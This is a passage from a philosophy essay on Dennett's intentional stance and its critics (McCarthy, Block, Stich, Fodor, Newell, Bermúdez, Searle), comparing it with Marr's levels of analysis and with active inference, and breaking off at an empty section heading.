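One objection to this reply is that how much an observer gains from the intentional stance depends on what else she knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely gains nothing by crediting it with beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without the intentional stance. If belief depends on what an observer gains, we are apparently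 not believers from their point of view.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern in the world, much as Pylyshyn's physiologist missed what all the calls to 911 had in common. If they calculated what would have happened in all those other cases and noticed that the outcomes were alike, they would have discovered the pattern for themselves. So an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works doesn't depend on the observer.

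Dennett illustrates this with a bet between a human and a Martian. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The human knows nothing about these details, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

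If the pattern is objective, the thermostat also has it to a tiny degree. Dennett accepts this, but he doubts that the thermostat's beliefs are about anything in particular. It has no concept of heat or a boiler. At most, it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F, it should do K. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment.

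Dennett then improves the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition connects its internal states more closely with the world and with each other, so there are fewer other jobs the machine could do. Eventually its states have only one workable interpretation, and we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett adds that such an interpretation is never the only one possible in principle. No single addition makes the device begin to represent the world. Searle would object that its states are still about the world only because of the people who use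 the device, however much they add to it.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought Dennett was too reluctant to ascribe beliefs to simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. By this standard, an ordinary thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. It also has the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs.

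McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms all have the same three beliefs. The vocabulary also helped him list possible faults when his own house was too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the temperature of the water. The actual fault was mechanical, a stuck valve.

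McCarthy tried to make the idea precise with a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He doubted that any single formula could define B for all machines, so he proposed a second predicate for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a particular machine. A good assignment includes the obvious consequences of its beliefs, is mostly consistent, and changes sensibly as information comes in. Under a good assignment, the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The assignment also contains no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does, so stones get none, and presumably neither would Dennett's lectern. The machine does not have to store the sentences anywhere. McCarthy's method differs from Dennett's in assigning beliefs to the machine's internal states, so an account that matched the behaviour but made no sense of the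 internal changes would be worse.

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's paper was published, McCarthy complained that Dennett's criteria for belief were too strong. He suspected that a system could have beliefs without goals, and suggested that Dennett required a full set of both in order to win over behaviourists. McCarthy compared this to starting the number system with 2 to persuade sceptics that numbers are worth having. He also regarded the intentional stance as a case of the design stance, arguing that a system needs something like beliefs to achieve its goals with limited information and computing power. He pointed out that we can sometimes predict what a faulty system will do without turning to physics. If an alarm clock runs slow, for example, we can allow for that and still predict when it will ring.

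McCarthy, however, was stricter than Dennett about chess programs. He thought that the beliefs of the programs of the time were almost always about particular positions, and that many of their weaknesses came from believing almost nothing general about chess. So he and Dennett agreed that even a very simple machine can have something like a belief, and that successfully predicting its behavior does not entitle us to credit it with whatever beliefs a human in its place would have.

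### When a pattern is real

The answer to the Martians depends on there being a pattern that they miss, but people also see patterns that may not be real, such as faces in clouds and destinies in horoscopes. Dennett discussed which patterns are real in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Every row started with groups of ten black dots alternating with groups of ten white ones, so that each frame had five black bars. A computer then added noise, in a different amount for most of the frames. One frame shows nearly perfect bars, some are speckled, and in the last the noise has wiped the bars out.

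The simplest way to send someone a frame is to list all 900 dots in order, which takes 900 bits. For the nearly perfect frame, describing the bars and then listing the wrong dots takes far fewer bits. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

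Information theory tells us how much shorter. If the computer has flipped a proportion p of the dots at random, the best code needs on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits, plus a few for describing the bars. With one dot in a hundred flipped, this is about 73 bits. With a quarter flipped, it is about 730, so even a heavily speckled frame has a real pattern. With half flipped it is 900, and describing the bars saves nothing. The last clause of Dennett's definition matters here. It takes about 10 bits to give the position of one wrong dot, so anyone who simply listed the 225 or so errors in the speckled frame would need 2,250 bits and might conclude that it had no pattern. A better code shows otherwise.

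Dennett's next example is closer to an agent. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and any other square turns off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and anyone who applies them will predict everything perfectly. But some arrangements of squares glide across the grid, others absorb them, and one could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such parts. One estimate for a self-copying machine containing such a computer is 10¹³ squares, which would fill a screen 3 kilometres wide if each square were a millimetre across.

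Such a computer could play chess, and an observer could predict its next move either by following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks or by asking what the best move for white is. The second method might fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it saves so much work that the occasional error hardly matters. McCarthy had already used the Game of Life to make a related point in 1979. He imagined robots that, unlike Nozick's Martians, are part of the world they want to predict. They know its one law and its starting position, but they cannot calculate what the other robots will do, because any simulation they run is slower than the world itself. McCarthy thought, without proof, that a successful robot would have to attribute beliefs and goals to the others.

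Astrology fails this standard because people have made money by selling horoscopes but not by betting on them. The standard also allows two different patterns to be real in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well, but they treat different lapses as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this as one more error in a good record, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. Many people will find that hard to accept when the case is a suicide, and a philosopher who thinks that beliefs are definite brain states will say that the facts about Ella's brain settle the question. Dennett concedes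 that a close look at her last moments would favour Brown, but taking that look means leaving the intentional stance.

### A machine that looks up every answer

A system could show the pattern and still, it seems, have no mind. Ned Block's example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* uses the example against the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Taken as a definition, the test makes intelligence depend only on behaviour. Dennett's criterion appears to do the same, so the example threatens it too.

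There are only finitely many messages that a judge could type in an hour. Block imagines programmers who write down every opening message the judge could send, including nonsense. For each one, they choose the reply that Block's Aunt Bubbles would give. They then write down everything the judge could say next, choose her reply to each, and so on until the hour is up. The machine finds the judge's words in this tree and prints the reply stored beneath them. It does as well as Aunt Bubbles would, but Block says it has the intelligence of a jukebox, because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

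Block grants that nobody could build the machine. A keyboard with 50 keys allows about 10⁸⁵ messages of fifty characters, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But he thinks intelligence still can't be defined as passing the test. That definition would make an unintelligent machine that passed as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with other laws of physics.

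Dennett could say that the machine has too little contact with the world, since its only sense is a keyboard, and the improved thermostat had to respond to changes in its surroundings before its states were about anything. This is a limited defence, because programmers with unlimited storage could also list a response to every possible sequence of camera images. The size of the table is a better defence. Dennett points out that a system's complexity tends to multiply with each small addition to what it can do, so anything of a realistic size that behaves like a person must produce its behaviour far more economically. Rich and flexible behaviour is therefore good evidence that any machine we could actually meet, including a language model, is not such a table. But Dennett also says that predictability is *all there is* to being a believer, and Block's example seems to me to succeed against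 that stronger claim.

Dennett once conceded that we would stop regarding some people as believers if we discovered that they were organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, replies that the puppets would be as predictable as before, so by Dennett's criterion they should keep their beliefs. One could plausibly answer that the best predictions would now come from treating the Martians as the agents. But then we have to know where the behaviour comes from before we can say whose beliefs it reveals.

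### Believers who reason badly

Stich's main complaint concerns rationality. If an intentional system believes everything it ought to believe, he argues, then people are not intentional systems. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. The customer assumes that he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich also imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose data logically implied that his factory was about to explode. Nobody could have known this at the time, because the theorem needed to prove it came six months later. A perfectly rational agent would have believed it anyway, so if we described Oscar as one, we could not excuse him for not knowing.

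Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The first is that a description in terms of beliefs breaks down when someone is irrational, and we have to fall back on the design stance. Stich thinks this is false of everyday mistakes, since we can coherently describe a man as having miscalculated his bank balance. The second reply is that we start with an ideal agent and then allow for particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Dennett was wary of this at first. He compared setting a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves in each game. Later he accepted that we learn from experience how people go wrong, but he insisted that we add this knowledge to a framework of ideal rationality.

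Stich prefers the second reply but would drop the ideal. In his view, we measure other people against ourselves. When we say that the boy believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it. We can therefore describe mistakes that we might make ourselves, and we have trouble only with bizarre ones. If a program reasoned perfectly but in a very unfamiliar way, it would be an excellent candidate for belief on Dennett's view, but on Stich's we would struggle to say what it believed.

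Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, raise an objection to theories like Stich's. A three-year-old who hears his father talk about the analytic/synthetic distinction may well think that his father has beliefs the child himself could not express. This thought is surely true, but it would contradict itself if attributing a belief always meant comparing it with something one could say oneself.

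They mainly dispute Dennett's claim that we could predict nothing without assuming rationality. They point out that attributing beliefs would still be useful if people drew the obvious conclusion only 87 per cent of the time. We can also predict failures of reasoning. If a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, we can expect him to fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Everyone can predict that the moon will look larger to their friends when it is near the horizon, though psychologists disagree about why. And we expect the newspaper to arrive tomorrow because the newsboy intends to bring it, whatever his reasons, and people generally do what they intend.

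Dennett had discussed a case like the chess player's. He agreed that we predict lapses in terms of belief, but called such predictions loose generalisations that a scientist would eventually restate from the design or physical stance. The newsboy example also supports his view more than Fodor and Lepore allow, because someone who reliably does what he intends meets one requirement of practical rationality. The moon illusion is a harder case for Dennett because it seems to involve no reasoning.

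Dennett also argues from evolution that natural selection has designed us to believe what we ought to believe. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but may live longer as a result. Fodor and Lepore add that if Dennett's argument worked, philosophers could use the fossil record to refute scepticism.

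These objections weaken the criterion but don't refute it. The strategy can work even when people aren't perfectly rational, and some successful predictions aren't evidence of rationality. An observer who has seen a chess program lose its queen to the same trap twenty times can predict the twenty-first loss without any view about the program's reasons. Successful predictions are better evidence of belief in new situations, where the observer can rely only on the beliefs and desires they attribute to the agent. Researchers have since proposed formal measures of goal-directedness that build on this idea.

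### Sentences in the head

Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them and cause what we do, so a pattern in behaviour is not enough. He took these structures to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". On this view, the neighbour's description of the woman works because one sentence in her brain means "it will rain" and another expresses her desire to stay dry.

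Dennett's best-known answer uses a remark he heard from the designer of a chess program, who said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from the way its processes worked together.

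*Real Patterns* makes the same point with dots. The first six frames came from a program that drew perfect bars and then added noise, which is how Fodor thinks of belief. Dennett also produced similar bars by scattering black dots more thickly around five positions, then repeatedly picking a small window at random and giving every dot in it the colour of the majority. This created sharp edges that nobody had drawn. A tendency can likewise be orderly because evolution, learning or design has favoured it, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Dennett quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who said that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would be absurd as a description of actual mental processes. She thought it was interesting because it described an order that is there whenever people act intentionally.

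He also rejects the claim that a pattern of this kind can have no effects. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour will affect the crowd less than changing its meaning. Searle requires a real level to have causal effects. Whether this example meets his requirement depends on whether a reliable difference of this sort is enough for causation.

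The queen example shows that attributing a belief to a program can help predict its moves even when no sentence inside the program matches that belief. It is less clear that the program had the belief. A person who thought she should get her queen out early might move a pawn to make way for it, or change her mind after reading a book on openings. If the program could do nothing comparable, it had the habit without most of what makes such a belief useful, and McCarthy's verdict that chess programs believed almost nothing general about chess looks right. Dennett can agree, because by his standard a state connected to so little else is closer to the thermostat's.

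### What a believer needs inside

Dennett admits that his criterion looks shallow, but he argues that it severely constrains what a believer is like inside. A device that we can predict in only a few situations can be very simple. A system that is predictable across as many situations as a person is has to take in information by several routes, combine it, and use the result for many purposes. Its internal state has to change to suit changes in its surroundings. Dennett says that such a system contains a representation of its environment, or has one implicit in its organisation.

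In Dennett's account, we attribute beliefs before we look for representations. Once we find that the intentional strategy works on something, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. A state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of the whole system, so the same state would represent nothing in a device that did nothing with it.

How the brain manages this is a separate question, and Dennett says that people who find the answer obvious confuse two claims. The first, which he considers established beyond doubt, is that descriptions in terms of belief pick out a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain produces the one in behaviour, with a separate state for each belief and parts that correspond to words. In 1981 he thought some loose version of the second claim would probably prove correct. He reasoned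 that because a brain is finite but can learn new words, theories and behaviour almost without limit, it must have some economical and extendable way of representing things, and human language was the only model of such a system anyone had.

He summed up this argument as "what else could it be?" and thought it a good reason to pursue the hypothesis, but not to assume it was true. Every detailed version so far had itself grown unmanageably complex. A machine that met his criterion by some other means would weaken the case for inner sentences, but it would give no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

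## Whether Marr's top level and the intentional level are the same

Marr and Dennett each described three tiers, and readers often pair the computational level with the intentional stance, the algorithmic level with the design stance, and the implementation level with the physical stance. Few people dispute the bottom pair, since both concern physical parts. The top pair is more doubtful, because a cash register has a description at Marr's top level, and if that level were the intentional one, we would have to credit the register with beliefs and desires. The pairing looks plausible because Marr and Dennett both set the mechanism aside and asked what a system ought to do in its situation.

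Dennett largely accepted the pairing. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), he named three assumptions that he shared with Marr and the computer scientist Allen Newell, in passages that Clark (2001) and Cattell (2001) quote. All three men thought that a researcher can specify the function a system computes independently of the other levels. They were optimistic that cognitive systems have functions definite enough to specify, and they treated psychology as reverse engineering, that is, as working out why an existing thing has the design it has. In stating the first assumption, Dennett identified the function computed with "the knowledge level or intentional level", as if the terms were synonyms.

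He also reported that the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and others had objected to Marr that natural selection does not set goals in advance as engineers do. Chirimuuta later made a similar objection. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij have since attacked the third assumption. They argue that reverse engineering a substance and reverse engineering a computer are incompatible procedures, so success with one is no guide to the other.

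### Newell's knowledge level

Computer engineers describe a machine in layers, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the symbols that a program manipulates. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed one more layer above the program. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. Its behavior follows a single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality: the agent selects any action that it knows will lead to one of its goals.

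"Selects" here means only that the action joins a list of candidates. For a goal G, the list is

S(G) = {a : the agent knows that action a leads to G}

and an agent with two goals prefers actions that are on both lists, S(G₁) ∩ S(G₂). Suppose the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry and to save money. Taking the umbrella or calling a taxi would keep her dry, and taking the umbrella or walking without one would save money, so the principle picks the umbrella. If she owned two umbrellas, it would not choose between them. If no action were on both lists, we would also have to know which goal she preferred, and if she were unsure what her actions would lead to, we would need something like the calculation of expected value.

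Newell thought that no such additions would settle every case. His example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady or the Tiger?", in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he must marry. The princess learns which is which and signals a door to him, and the story ends there. Even someone who knew everything she knew and wanted could not tell which door she chose. Newell therefore called the knowledge level "radically incomplete", whereas a full description of a program or circuit determines what the machine will do next.

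Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour. No structure in the machine is the knowledge by itself. An unlimited number of facts about a single chess position could matter to a good player, such as whether the queen can take a pawn now, or could if the bishop moved. The player works these out as needed instead of storing them all. An agent at this level also knows everything that follows from what it knows. Newell knew that people don't, and accepted this as a limit of the approximation. It works well for predicting that a man can find his own bedroom, but badly for predicting whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up.

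Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same role in both accounts. But he read Dennett as saying that the knowledge level exists only in the eye of the observer, whereas Newell took it to be as real as the other layers of a computer. He said that the knowledge level assumes aboutness and does not explain it, and that his principle of rationality was not meant to address the idea that a rational agent must be able to give reasons for what it does.

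### Pylyshyn and Anderson

Pylyshyn distinguished a semantic level, a symbolic level and a biological level (physical in a machine). Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the Field*, illustrate the first two with someone who does badly on a memory test. At the semantic level, a psychologist explains the result by the information she failed to recall, and at the symbolic level by the capacity of her memory. McClamrock pairs these three levels with Marr's, and the LibreTexts chapter *Levelling the Field* credits both men with a single "tri-level hypothesis". But Kersten and colleagues point out that Marr's levels are kinds of question an investigator can ask, whereas Pylyshyn thought that a separate level exists only where there are generalisations that no other vocabulary can express.

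The psychologist John Anderson added another candidate for the top row in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). In his method, rational analysis, a researcher states the goal of a mental ability, describes the environment and the limits on computation, works out the best behaviour under those conditions, and checks whether people behave that way. For example, a good memory should keep ready whatever its owner is most likely to need. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler counted the words in *New York Times* headlines and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. This likelihood fell along a curve with much the same shape as that of human forgetting.

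Anderson grouped his rational level with Marr's computational level and Newell's knowledge level. His analysis shows that forgetting names as they drop out of the news is a good policy, but a person who forgets a name doesn't do so for that reason, hasn't adopted the policy, and may regret its effects. So a description can use the word "rational" and belong to the top level of a scheme without mentioning anyone's reasons.

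### One chess program in both schemes

| Marr's level | The program at that level | Dennett's stance | What an observer expects | Other names for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | It maps each position to the move with the best guaranteed result, which suits a game in which the opponent also plays to win | Intentional | It will leave the knight alone, because it knows that taking it would cost a rook | Knowledge, semantic or rational level |
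| Algorithmic | It searches six moves ahead, scores the final positions by the pieces left, and works back to a choice | Design | It will reply within its time limit, and from its stored openings if it can | Symbol or symbolic level |
| Implementation | Memory cells hold the board, and logic circuits compare the scores | Physical | It will stop if the chip overheats | Device, circuit or biological level |

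For this program, the top row fits together well. If V(p) is the value of position p to the player about to move, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then in a position where the game is not over

V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p after m)

because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. The best move is the one that gives this maximum. Nobody can calculate V for most chess positions, but an observer who takes the intentional stance will expect roughly the moves that the formula recommends.

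A program can have a complete description at Marr's top level even when describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is not useful. Suppose a programmer tests a chess display by writing a player that always makes the first legal move in alphabetical order. This player has a complete top-level description, because it computes a definite function and we can explain why that function suits its task. But an observer who expects it to protect its queen will soon be wrong, and saying that it wants to make alphabetical moves adds nothing to the rule.

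Marr's questions also apply to parts of a system. One component of an ordinary chess program lists the legal moves in a position, and Marr could ask what function it computes and why a chess program needs it, just as he did for early vision. Dennett's observer predicts what the whole player will do, and she does not need to suppose that the component wants to list moves.

A pocket calculator shows that the function can belong in Dennett's middle row, the design stance. Someone who enters 7 × 8 expects 56 because calculators are designed to multiply, and she can expect this without knowing the algorithm. Saying that the calculator knows its tables and wants to give the right answer would predict nothing new. It would also mislead her if the 7 key stopped working, because an agent that wanted the right answer might add 8 to 6 × 8, while the calculator would still multiply whatever numbers reached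 it.

"Why" also means different things in the two schemes. The answer to Marr's "why" may be a fact that the system has no access to. A cash register adds because amounts of money add, but that is not the register's own reason for adding. In the intentional stance, "why" is a question about what the agent wants. The woman takes her umbrella because she wants to stay dry, and this explanation holds whether or not local weather statistics justify her confidence that it will rain.

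### Persons and their parts

Dennett drew a relevant distinction between personal and sub-personal explanations in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), two years before he published on the intentional stance. A man who snatches his hand from a hot stove can explain that it hurt, but he cannot add much about how he could tell that it hurt, because he just could. His explanation is personal. A physiologist can continue the explanation with nerves and reflexes, which is sub-personal because these are events in the man's body rather than things he feels or does.

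de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007), in *Beyond persons*, give a case in which we need both. John drives to the supermarket because he wants milk and thinks they have some there. If he has a mild stroke on the way and crashes, his beliefs and desires do not explain the crash, and we have to consider what happened in his brain. The distinction is different from the one between conscious and unconscious, since a person can have beliefs that she is not conscious of.

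Marr's theory of vision is subpersonal. The woman sees dark clouds, but she does not take the second derivative of the light on her retinas, even if her visual system does. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble complain that Marr tended to treat the content of such computations as the content of what the whole animal perceives. In their view, the visual system's internal states have content only because they help the animal deal with its surroundings.

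The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez asks how personal and subpersonal explanations connect, and calls this the interface problem. Marr's levels seem to offer an answer. Personal explanations could specify what the mind does, and the algorithmic and implementation levels could explain how and where the brain does it.

In *Philosophy of Psychology* (2005), Bermúdez argues that this will not work because Marr's method needs a clearly defined task. Early vision has one, because it is specialised and takes in only a narrow range of information, so the moon illusion persists even in people who know about it. But when the woman decides whether to take her umbrella, almost anything she knows could matter, including that her son borrowed it or that she is about to go to a wedding, so it is hard to say what the function's inputs are. Bermúdez adds that even if researchers could define the function for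 one such ability, they could not do so for the mind as a whole, which has no task definite enough to yield an algorithm. He says theories like Marr's concern parts of an agent "rather than... the agent itself as a thinking and acting organism".

### The reply in *Theoria*

Jurjako's *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* (*Theoria*, 2025) answers both points. A person who sees sunshine and hears rain can conclude that it is sunny and raining. Such ordinary reasoning can draw on any kind of information, yet a researcher can still ask which conclusions it draws from which premises, whether it follows Bayesian rules or some form of logic, and which parts of the brain carry it out. Nobody has yet found an algorithm for all such reasoning, but that does not show that the question is misguided. As Jurjako notes, Cooper and Peebles (2015) also observe that Marr applied his levels mainly to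 components, but they do not infer that he had to.

For the mind as a whole, Jurjako turns to active inference, a theory on which organisms survive by avoiding states that are improbable for creatures of their kind. A fish, for instance, should avoid being out of water. The improbability of a sensory signal s is its surprisal, −log P(s). This is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory proposes that organisms minimise a quantity called free energy:

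F = D[Q(h) ‖ P(h | s)] − log P(s)

Here h is a hypothesis about what caused the signal, Q is the organism's current estimate, and D measures how far the estimate is from the correct posterior probability. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. An organism can reduce free energy by improving its estimate or by acting so that it receives less surprising signals. For example, someone who expects a glass on the table and sees none can stop expecting one or put one there.

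To choose a plan π, the organism estimates the free energy it can expect:

G(π) = −E[D(Q(h | s, π) ‖ Q(h | π))] − E[log P(s | C)]

The first term favours plans that are likely to teach the agent something. In the second, C stands for the agent's preferences, which the theory encodes as the signals the agent expects to receive. Jurjako illustrates the trade-off with a choice between a familiar restaurant and a new one. Suppose that the familiar one is certain to be good, the new one is equally likely to be good or bad, and one meal there will show which. The diner chooses the restaurant with the lower score. If her preferences give a good meal a probability of 0.9, then with logarithms to base 2 the familiar restaurant scores 0.15 and the new one 0.74, so she chooses the familiar one. If they give it 0.7, the scores are 0.51 and 0.13, and she tries the new one.

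The 0.9 functions partly as a desire, which is how Jurjako answers critics who say the theory has no place for wanting. Minimising free energy is then the computational level for the whole organism. Models of particular abilities supply the algorithms, and populations of neurons implement them. Jurjako accepts that active inference may be wrong and offers it only as proof that Marr's levels *can* apply to a whole mind.

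I think it does show that, so Bermúdez was wrong to call it impossible. But it does much less to solve the interface problem. Supporters of active inference apply the same mathematics to a single cell, with its membrane as the boundary between inside and outside. If a cell also minimises free energy, doing so cannot be what gives the diner a reason to stay with her usual restaurant. Jurjako also warns against confusing the "beliefs" in these models, which are probability distributions and typically subpersonal, with what a person believes. He argues that some of them can still implement a person's beliefs and desires because they play similar roles. Perhaps they can, but Bermúdez's question leaves open which roles are enough.

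### Can a brain believe anything?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would object to this way of talking. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they collected passages in which scientists write that the brain believes, interprets or decides. Francis Crick, for example, wrote that what we see is what our brain believes is there. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that such words make sense only of a living human being and of things that behave like one. A brain doesn't behave like a human being, so they consider it nonsense, rather than false, to say that a brain believes something.

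Dennett answered them in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). He pointed out that he had already distinguished people from their parts in 1969, and he agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. But he thought that a part can have something like a belief, without many of the usual implications, and that scientists had found it useful to say so. The usefulness comes from a method Dennett had described in 1994. A designer first specifies what a robot should know and want, then divides the work among simpler sub-agents, and keeps dividing it until each job is simple enough for a machine. The finished explanation can then leave out the psychological words.

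Bennett and Hacker replied that a weakened sense of "believe" needs its own explanation. This is easy to give for a chess program. A programmer who says that a component "knows" how knights move means that it contains the right table of moves, and she can show us the table. Dennett's defence covers her, but it doesn't cover someone who says only that a woman took her umbrella because her brain decided to, since he has just attributed her decision to an organ.

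Their rule forbids us to say that a chip thinks, but it doesn't settle what we may say of a whole machine that behaves enough like a person. For a program built on a language model, it is not obvious whether the whole is the network alone or the network together with the software that stores its notes and carries out its actions.

### From computing to having reasons

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble think that even very simple artificial agents must be described as wholes. They discuss a simulated agent that Randall Beer evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer analysed its neural network and its surroundings as one dynamical system, and could explain its behaviour without mentioning internal representations. They reply that he still had to describe the agent as catching circles and avoiding diamonds in order to know which movements to explain. This seems right, but they also say that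 such agents are not rational, so on their own account we can describe what a whole machine does without attributing reasons to it.

When an engineer shows that a chess program searches six moves ahead and picks the move with the best guaranteed score, she has established what it computes and how. An observer can predict the program better by adding that it did not take the knight because it did not want to lose its rook. On Dennett's view, the program has that reason if such predictions are rich and reliable enough. If having a reason requires more, such as being able to state it or weigh it against others, the engineer's analysis does not show that the program has one. Similarly, a researcher who discovers a procedure for addition inside a language model learns how the model gets its sums right, but not whether it had any reason for doing them.

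## Searle's argument that a computer has no intentional level of its own

In *The Explanation of Cognition*, John Searle argued that a machine runs a program only relative to the people who use it, and that the same is true of any knowledge or goals we find in it. On this view, even an engineer's finding that a chess program searches six moves ahead, which doesn't depend on the machine having reasons, is not a fact about the machine itself. Without us, the circuits would behave the same way, but they would not be computing anything. Searle's main target was research on the brain. He thought that Marr and others had taken a description that fits computers because people use them and applied it to the brain, which has no user.

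His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A level of description explains what a system does only if something at that level helps to cause it.
2. A rule helps to cause behaviour only when an agent is following the rule. Behaviour that merely fits a rule has other causes.
3. Symbols, information and computation exist only relative to an observer, unless someone is deliberately working through the steps.
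4. So an algorithm in the brain needs either an interpreter outside the brain or an agent inside it. An outside interpreter is not among the causes of what the brain does, and an inner agent would already have the abilities that the algorithm was meant to explain.
5. So there is no level of algorithms between a person's intentions and her neurons.

An ordinary computer has outside interpreters, its programmers and users, and its states are about chess or the weather only because of those people. Few of Searle's critics deny that an explanation has to cite real causes, but they dispute most of the rest of his argument.

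### Ludwig and the tennis ball

Searle's dog Ludwig was good at catching tennis balls that bounced off a wall. On a theory like Marr's, Ludwig's brain turns a flat image into a three-dimensional description of the scene and uses an algorithm to work out where his mouth should go. Under one possible rule that Searle writes out, Ludwig must match the angle at which the ball leaves the wall to the angle at which it arrived, and put his mouth on a parabola whose shape depends on the ball's speed and elasticity, minus a little for air resistance. Ludwig could not become aware of following this rule even in principle.

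An engineer building a robot dog might well give it such a rule. Searle objects that, on this theory, the dog Ludwig does a great deal of mathematics, while the theory omits that he is a conscious animal trying to catch a ball. To decide whether Ludwig follows the rule, Searle lists eight features of cases in which someone clearly follows one, such as his example of a visitor driving on the left in Britain.

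| Feature of rule following | The visitor to Britain | The rule ascribed to Ludwig |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the rule helps to cause the behaviour | She keeps left because of the rule | Kept |
| The rule sets a standard for the agent | If she drifts to the right, she has made a mistake by her own standard | Missing |
| It matters which of several equivalent rules she follows | "Keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would produce the same driving, but it isn't her rule | Kept |
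| The agent is conscious of the rule, or could be | She can call it to mind even when it has become a habit | Missing |
| The rule uses only concepts the agent has | She knows what "left" means | Missing, since dogs have no concept of elasticity |
| Following it is voluntary | She could break it, because there is a gap between having a reason and acting on it | Missing |
| It is open to interpretation and to other considerations | She swerves around a pothole | Missing |
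| It operates in real time | It guides her for as long as she applies it | Missing, since the computation seems to be instantaneous |

Explanations like Marr's clearly keep only two of the eight features, the causal role and the difference between equivalent rules. Searle doubts that anyone can keep these two and drop the others, because all eight belong to the behaviour of rational agents.

In *To Think or Not to Think*, a review of an earlier book by Searle, Rapaport (1988) points out that when two rules give the same outputs, a machine may use one and not the other. For example, one calculator might multiply 6 by 8 by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table. An engineer can tell them apart by timing them or by damaging an entry in the table. Rapaport adds that a program can also store information about which rules it uses and what they are for, which would partly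 supply the awareness that Searle finds missing. Still, neither calculator follows its rule as a driver follows the rules of the road, and it is unclear whether there is anything between following a rule in that way and merely behaving as the rule describes.

### The falling stone and the eye reflex

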